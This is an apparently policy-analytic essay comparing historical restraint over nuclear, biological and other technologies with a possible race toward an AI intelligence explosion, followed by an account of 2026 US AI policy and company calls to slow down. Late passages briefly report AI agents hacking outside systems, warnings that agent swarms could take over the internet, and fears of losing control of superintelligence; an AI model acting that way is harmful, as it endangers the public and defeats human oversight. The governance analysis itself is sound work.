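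Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew. He also describes a smaller scare in which ignorance of the enemy made matters worse. In late 1942 American scientists began to worry that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and by mid-1943 some of them were working out how to make such a poison themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals tends to make a race more dangerous. The wartime record is more mixed, because news about a rival speeds people up if the rival is close and slows them down if it is far behind.

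### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might destroy the world. It might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more energy, heat the neighbouring air and perhaps spread the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to press ahead because they feared a German bomb, while trying to quantify the risk.

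In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said he had calculated in 1942 that a bomb was "incredibly unlikely" to ignite the atmosphere. He said this quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, and that Emil Konopinski then did a better calculation at Los Alamos. Bethe said he was completely certain that the atmosphere was safe by the time of the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. His worry that morning was that a part he had helped design might fail.

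Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose, mostly as radiation from fast-moving electrons. When unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made disaster look more likely. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei would fuse if they collided hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. They still concluded that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

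The losses came closest to the gains at around a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of fuel, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. LA-602 nevertheless ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

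People often tell this story as if leaders knowingly risked destroying the world. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, went further and wrote that physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere only after the Trinity test. Bethe's account that they did so beforehand is more reliable, since he did one of the calculations himself. The confusion may come from the written report, which is dated 1946. Compton does seem to have considered some level of risk acceptable, though. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after the calculated odds of disaster came out just below a limit, which Horgan gives as one in three million and other accounts give as three in a million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

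Ord still criticizes how the scientists handled the question. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people checking wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a separate team should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. He also points to the 1954 Castle Bravo test. American scientists predicted a five-megaton explosion, but it was three times as large because a form of lithium they had thought inert turned out to be excellent fuel.

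An error as large as Bravo's would have eliminated the margin of 1.6, but it wouldn't have made up for a bomb that was more than a hundred thousand times too small. Bravo is a good reason to distrust a single calculation, but it is only weak evidence that Trinity was a gamble.

The most important difference from AI is that the physicists could assume the worst at each step and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because no accepted theory limits what such a system might do. American leaders also never had to respond to a worrying answer. The closest German parallel is an anecdote Ord quotes from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. In it, the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise Speer that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler was "plainly not delighted", but he sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire, and the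 risk doesn't seem to have been decisive.

### The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race by bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner before the war ended. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the idea. In hindsight, the plan would have revealed little to the Soviets, because their spies already had the main secrets.

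In 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear bombs once a system of international control was working. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the financier who presented it to the United Nations, an international authority would own or control all the world's nuclear resources and carry out its own inspections. In *The Future of Arms Control*, written in the late 1980s, the physicist Goldberger says that most UN members supported the plan but the Soviet Union objected to the ownership, the enforcement and the order of the steps.

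The two governments disagreed about which steps should come first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while America still had bombs. Moscow proposed banning and destroying existing weapons first and adding controls later, which would have required America to disarm before it could check anything. Stalin was also already building a bomb, so he might have rejected any plan that required him to stop. Some American scientists thought that Washington gave up too easily. In November 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a proposal in which a committee at Brookhaven, a government laboratory, criticised the American delegation for presenting its terms as take-it-or-leave-it.

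After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Washington debated whether to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". A memorandum by members of the Atomic Energy Commission, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the bomb.

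Their reasons were partly practical. Nobody knew whether the Super would work, and Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains that developing it would take resources from fission bombs, which could already deter a Soviet attack. But most members also wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" would "wholly outweigh any military advantage", since there was no limit to how powerful such a bomb could be. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil in any light and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge might work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its large stock of fission bombs.

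President Harry Truman approved the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. In his final meeting on the subject, which lasted only a few minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build one. His advisers said yes, and he concluded that he had no choice. Goldberger knows of no serious attempt to negotiate a ban first, although checking compliance would have been relatively simple while no hydrogen bomb existed. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in 1953 and a more advanced design in 1955.

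An American pause would probably not have stopped the Soviet project. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken a pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Truman didn't necessarily have to go ahead at once. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government declassified the committee's report, judged the committee's advice basically correct. If America could deter an attack with the bombs it already had, it could have waited for evidence of a Soviet Super before building its own. A government can't count on being able to wait like this with AI if the first intelligence explosion might give a rival a decisive strategic advantage.

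### Giving up biological weapons, and cheating

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did this even though the country had a stockpile and large field trials in the Pacific had suggested that such weapons could be effective over wide areas.

Nixon's advisers had other doubts. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and might spread back to the side that used them. America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so germs added little. They were also cheap, which meant that American work on them might show weaker countries how to threaten the United States. Public opinion mattered too, after a 1968 accident near an army testing ground in Utah killed thousands of sheep. (The cause was nerve gas, a chemical weapon, but the public controversy covered both kinds.)

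The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists had told their leaders that the new genetics might produce new weapons, and many officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the Soviet programme as the best example of a government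 secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

The fraud lasted for almost two decades, yet it never gave the Soviet Union a usable advantage over the United States, which still had its nuclear deterrent. Because of that deterrent, Nixon could stop without knowing what Moscow would do. He could accept the trust game's outcome in which only the rival races. A leader who thought that a secret intelligence explosion could make a cheating rival impossible to punish would need much better evidence of compliance than Nixon did.

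### A pause by scientists

Researchers were the first to call for restraint over recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. They feared they might accidentally make bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. Some experiments required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous were to remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the fears came to seem exaggerated.

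Scientists held back for only a few months, and most of them expected to resume. Still, they stopped before anybody had been hurt, which is rare. Pausing was easier because the field was small, public agencies provided much of the money, and a short delay did little harm. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI research in the 2020s has many more people and far more private money, and its companies would lose customers during a pause. The Soviet Union's conduct is also a warning, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was hiring other biologists to use the same techniques for weapons.

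### Countries that gave up the bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for them. The country was neutral, was close to the Soviet Union, and had the scientists and reactors to build a bomb. But the weapons would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and they might have made Sweden a target in a war it could otherwise avoid. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organisation strongly opposed the weapons. Many officers expected American help in a war anyway. The government postponed a decision for years while allowing some research. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

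South Africa went further and built six bombs. Its white minority government was isolated, and it feared Soviet influence and Cuban troops in nearby Angola. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, the Cubans were leaving, the Cold War was ending and the bombs were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. He ordered the bombs destroyed, and South Africa joined the treaty in 1991. He told the public about the bombs in 1993. He was also preparing for the end of white rule, and some historians suspect that his government didn't want to leave the weapons to its successor. International inspectors later examined the sites and records and found no sign that any bombs remained.

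These decisions give some hope that most countries would show restraint, but less hope that the leaders of a race would. Neither Sweden nor South Africa could have dominated the world with a few bombs. Both faced a regional threat or wanted the bomb partly as a bargaining tool, so diplomacy or an ally could provide much of the same security. A middle-sized country considering its own superintelligence project might well reason like Sweden. The United States and China seem less likely to, as long as each regards the other as its main threat.

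### The test ban and the treaty against missile defence

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis the year before had made both John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev eager for an agreement. Tests in these places were also fairly easy to detect from abroad.

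Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have needed inspections. Goldberger reports that the Americans wanted seven or eight inspections a year and the Soviets would accept two or three. They might have compromised on four or five, but the negotiators never seriously tried. Kennedy also doubted that he could win over the Senate and his military chiefs, who had demanded a vigorous underground testing programme as a condition of supporting even the partial ban. The governments gave up the tests that caused visible harm, and the air became cleaner. They continued to develop new weapons with underground tests, which caused no such harm.

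The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists and strategists had argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, and that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put this argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected it, but his government signed the treaty five years later. *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that the American experts' ideas had spread to the Soviet Union and become the basis of the treaty. If so, governments can change their view of what is dangerous, but in this case it took more than a decade of contacts, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time.

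Good arguments weren't the only reason for the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes agreements meant to bring disarmament, to make the balance of forces more stable, and to gain an advantage over a rival, and shows how the treaty served all three aims. A politician who distrusted Moscow could support it for a different reason from an activist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Missile defences were also much easier to give up because they were very expensive and neither country had one that worked well. Goldberger says the United States wasted $7 billion on its only site, in North Dakota.

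The United States and the Soviet Union failed to stop another weapon at about the same time. In 1968 American officials were considering a ban on missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets, which only the United States seemed close to having. Before serious talks could begin, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and a new administration took office in Washington. The United States gave up its chance to negotiate while it was ahead and deployed the missiles, partly to overcome Soviet defences that the ABM Treaty soon limited. The Soviet Union then built its own.

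### The case against relying on treaties

Michaela Dodge is much more pessimistic about this history in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026). She argues that the United States strictly obeys treaties, while hostile governments ignore any rule that becomes inconvenient and use negotiations to restrict the American weapons that worry them most. She also rejects the idea that American restraint encourages restraint elsewhere. China greatly expanded its forces after America stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and delayed modernising its arsenal. In the foreword, Keith Payne argues that better political relations lead countries to limit their weapons, rather than the other way round.

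A lot of evidence supports this. The Soviet biological programme is a very clear case of cheating, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Germany and Japan cheated on their agreements between the world wars. South Africa disarmed after its enemies had become less threatening, as Payne would predict.

Dodge's use of the ABM Treaty is less convincing. She notes that the Soviet Union added many warheads after 1972, although supporters of the treaty had expected limits on defence to slow the growth of missile forces. After America withdrew in 2002, it agreed with Russia on further cuts. But the Cold War had ended by then, and Russia could no longer afford a huge arsenal. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. Dodge also says the treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but Goldberger points out that it allowed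 a research programme.

Goldberger concedes that the number of warheads rose, but thinks the treaty avoided a costly race between missiles and defences. Nobody can know how many warheads each side would have built without it. He also credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of countries that openly had nuclear weapons to six in the late 1980s, instead of the 20 or so that one might have predicted in the 1960s. American security guarantees probably contributed to that too.

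The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked largely because cheating was hard to hide, so an argument for an AI treaty doesn't have to assume that the other side is honest. Dodge's warning is most relevant to agreements like the Biological Weapons Convention, which a government can violate inside ordinary-looking laboratories, and AI research also happens in ordinary-looking buildings.

### Counting the cases of restraint

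Researchers have tried to look beyond famous examples by collecting cases systematically. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys many in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a planned Soviet internet. Teller wanted a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas later commented that his list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation.

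AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
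- Nuclear power has faced bans in some countries and expensive rules in others. AI Impacts thinks that safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical rules kept companies from running them in time.

These cases show that norms and regulators can hold back technologies worth huge sums. Regulators have a particular reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something good. However, AI Impacts stresses that it's unclear who had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. For example, a drug company wouldn't have earned most of the value of ending a pandemic early. By contrast, a company that builds the best AI can sell it, and a government that controls it might gain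 power over its rivals.

The way researchers find cases also limits what they can show. AI Impacts collects candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studies the promising ones. This method can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens. It also can't easily show what causes restraint, because a factor present in every case studied, such as public opposition, may have been just as common when governments went ahead. Some of Maas's examples may be ordinary failures rather than restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

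Selection effects can also hide cases of restraint. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that countries built, while a rejected proposal is likely to end up in a footnote or a classified file. People may later decide that an abandoned technology could never have worked. So a list of restrained technologies may miss many good cases, even if it includes many weak ones.

The count is most complete for nuclear weapons, because historians have looked for all the programmes, whatever their outcome. Maas counts about 31 to 38 that countries started or considered. Ten countries, including South Africa, are known or widely believed to have built a bomb, so roughly 70% of the programmes stopped before that point.

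That is an impressive record for limiting the spread of a weapon, but it is less reassuring about a technology that could cause a global catastrophe the first time somebody builds it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as risky as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everybody, restraint by 70% of countries, or even 95%, wouldn't be enough.

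### What separates pursuit from restraint, and where AI fits

The table sorts the military decisions by what leaders seem to have expected at the time. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Decision | Expected military value | Available substitute | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States, 1942 | Very high | None | No | Built |
| Hydrogen bomb, United States, 1950 | High but disputed | Fission bombs | Yes, once somebody tested one | Built |
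| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | Given up |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union, 1970s | Fairly high | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | Expanded in secret |
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden, 1960s | Moderate | Conventional forces, hope of American help | Partly | Given up |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa, 1989 | Falling | Better relations with neighbours and the West | Yes, with inspections | Dismantled |
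| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Moderate | Underground tests | Yes | Stopped |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Doubtful | Threat of retaliation | Yes | Limited |

Expected military value fits the results best. Leaders went ahead when they thought that a weapon might be decisive, or that they couldn't tolerate a rival having it alone. By this measure, AI looks much more like the atomic bomb in 1942 or the hydrogen bomb in 1950 than biological weapons in 1969, at least to a leader who believes in an intelligence explosion. A leader who doesn't believe in one has no reason to seek it, but also little reason to stop companies from causing it. Roosevelt's uranium committee shows that a government can stay unconvinced for years, but the US changed its mind quickly after Oliphant's visit.

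Having a substitute for a dangerous technology makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it. Truman had fission bombs and still wanted a hydrogen bomb. For AI, the obvious substitute is less dangerous AI. A government that kept people in charge of AI research could still use existing systems for medicine, business and defence, much as the 1963 test ban let countries keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests. This may be the most hopeful comparison, because leaders wouldn't have to give up AI to avoid an intelligence explosion. But this substitute is good enough only if rivals accept the same limit, or if a slower country can still defend itself.

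The ability to check on other countries seems to have affected whether states kept their promises more than whether they made them. America gave up biological weapons with hardly any way to check on the Soviet Union, and built the hydrogen bomb even though it could have detected a foreign test. Shulman and Armstrong expected AI to be much harder to check than nuclear weapons, because AI needs only skilled people and computers, not rare materials and special equipment. Their argument was more convincing in 2011 than it is now, because the most capable models now need enormous data centres. But an inspector can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is serving customers or improving AI.

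Visible harm helped produce the nuclear test ban, and accidents turned the public against nuclear power. AI Impacts finds that opponents of a technology still cite such incidents decades later. The public doesn't always draw the same lesson as experts. Many people took the Chernobyl disaster as an argument against all reactors, not just badly designed ones. An AI accident might have a similar effect if it were serious enough to frighten people but limited enough that they could still respond. Fallout built up over years of testing, but a fast intelligence explosion might leave only months between the first clear warning and a loss of control.

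High costs helped stop the Swedish bomb and American missile defence. They have less effect on AI because investors cover most of them and each new model can earn money. Maas considers this one of the main reasons restraint will be harder, since countries have more often abandoned projects that needed many years of spending before producing anything useful. He adds that a single institution often controlled the abandoned technology, which made it easier to stop.

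Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government owned the laboratories and weapons and employed the staff. De Klerk could do the same with South Africa's six nuclear bombs. An American president who wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would have to restrain several private companies, whose customers and shareholders would object. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but it too would be giving up work it hadn't started. But only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, far fewer than the number of laboratories that could do recombinant DNA experiments by the late 1970s. Informal restraint can collapse quickly when respected people stop supporting it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

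## Is the United States government pursuing an intelligence explosion?

The United States government is trying to stay ahead of China in AI, but there is little public evidence that it is trying to cause an intelligence explosion. President Trump talks about winning "superintelligence" and refuses to slow AI companies down, yet he says the dangers they warn about won't happen. His administration funds AI mainly to help other sciences. It leaves automated AI research to private companies, and no federal law limits how far they can take it.

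### A Manhattan Project for AI

The closest thing to an official call for an intelligence explosion came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would offer multi-year contracts to the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Defense Department would give orders for AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves them ahead of a supplier's other orders.

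The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is very close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so a successful programme might well have set off an intelligence explosion. But the commission didn't mention AI improving AI in its recommendation, and it seems to have wanted AGI itself, with no particular view about how fast it would arrive.

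Congress doesn't appear to have acted on the proposal, and the commission can't start a programme itself. The proposal also became less urgent when OpenAI announced the privately funded Stargate two months later.

### What the government funds

In November 2025, Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in the order that launched it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which the Department of Energy runs through its national laboratories. The department is to build a "closed-loop" platform, in which AI suggests an experiment, automated equipment carries it out and the results go back to the AI. The order's opening, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, describes America as in a race for global dominance in AI.

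Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under Genesis by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is a lot for a science programme, but only about 1% of the planned investment in Stargate. The projects named in a recent announcement include work on separating chemicals and on reasoning about what lies underground.

Genesis could still help an intelligence explosion indirectly. New materials might lead to better chips, and a company could copy methods for running laboratories without people. But no publicly announced federal programme appears to have automated AI research as its main aim. A secret programme is possible, as the Manhattan Project was secret, but it would need a huge number of advanced chips and some of the few people who know how to train frontier models, so it would be hard to hide from the companies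 that employ those people.

The government also pays frontier companies directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The contracts were meant to bring AI into military work, and they are small compared with what the companies spend on research.

### What it permits and what it forbids

The government has probably done more for automated AI research by removing rules than by spending money. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums it up as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that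 hold back American AI.

In a later executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave American "dominance across many domains" as one of his reasons.

In June, a further order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary government reviews of new models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to write a secret benchmark that determines which models count as frontier models. The NSA then runs the test. A company can ask in advance whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify.

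Officials may learn a good deal from these reviews about what new models can do. The reviews are less useful for spotting an intelligence explosion, because companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. A company worried about what a review might find could also decline to take part.

In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law to use (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The ban shows that this administration will stop a leading company when it sees a specific security threat, but its worry was about what outsiders could do with the models. Export law controls who receives a technology, so it would be an awkward way to stop a company from using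 a model in its own data centre to build the next one.

### The companies ask to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar reports that Amodei wanted AI companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also called for common standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did the same.

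Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

These men had reasons to say this whether or not they meant it, since the public was worried and AI agents had recently hacked outside systems. But each was asking for limits on his own business at the same time as the others. In the trust game, players would behave roughly this way if each wanted to stop but feared being the only one to do so. They needed someone to enforce an agreement, and the US government was the obvious candidate.

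### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump refused the next day, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he accepted a need for some regulation without saying what kind. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were talking about things that wouldn't happen.

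A day later Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the concerns were "a hoax" and that robots weren't going to take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

David Sacks, the investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy and co-chairs his council of science advisers, gave more detailed reasons. He told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their AI enabled a damaging cyberattack. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning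 that an established company was seeking rules that would keep newer rivals out.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, put more weight on China. He accepted the need for some guardrails but opposed a moratorium, and said America would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. He wanted the companies to lead in making AI safer.

Sacks is partly right that companies don't need permission. Any of them could pause on its own, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model later that month. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, and its pause does little to stop an intelligence explosion if a rival carries on. Amodei and Altman wanted limits that would apply to everyone, which no single company can provide. The liability argument is also weaker than it sounds, because a company has to worry about enormous claims only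 if its models might do enormous damage. The self-interest that Sacks describes is therefore some evidence that the danger is real.

Trump and his adviser Sacks also disagreed about what regulation would do. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the rules would help the biggest companies and hurt the small ones. Both still opposed the rules, and fear of losing to China would have been enough reason to do so.

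### A voluntary accord and a new name

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and changed his slogan to "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Under its main terms, each company promises to have robust internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of making these steps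 law later.

Some of the companies were already doing much of this. The main steps would also do little to slow an intelligence explosion, since a company could pass every audit while handing its research over to AI as fast as it liked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the one-page document deliberately light-touch. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Earlier that day, Trump had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI.

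Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order changed only the wording and did not set an official goal of building superintelligence. It keeps the definition of AI already in US law, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including spam filters. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. Trump had tested the name in an online vote, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

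The new vocabulary makes the government's statements harder to interpret. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying it will coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He more likely meant AI than superintelligence in the usual sense, because he described an existing lead and superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

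Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's appointment suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter. But the force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which would be unusual for a secret weapons project.

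Trump has since sounded slightly more cautious. On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He didn't announce any new policy.

### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed a more detailed plan for Congress. It includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block training runs or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, a rule aimed at the feedback that could drive an intelligence explosion. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They warned that people might be unable to control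 even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small business that adapts many models for its customers can't.

That objection is reasonable for a law covering every model, but much weaker for a law covering only companies able to train the most powerful models. Only a few companies have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion soon, and they are the ones asking for the law. Small models can be dangerous in other ways, especially when anyone can download and change them, but a government could regulate those dangers separately.

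VandeHei and Allen conclude that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Any slowing came from the companies. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

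### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to forbid what the president permits. This was the state of the main proposals in early December 2026:

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" abilities; also pauses the most advanced AI until new rules exist | Introduced in September, not law |
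| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | AI that improves itself or changes its own goals or controls, until an agency approves it | Announced in September, not law |
| Joint select committee on AI | Nothing by itself | Proposal from a think tank |

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping bill. It would ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules and approve advanced systems before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

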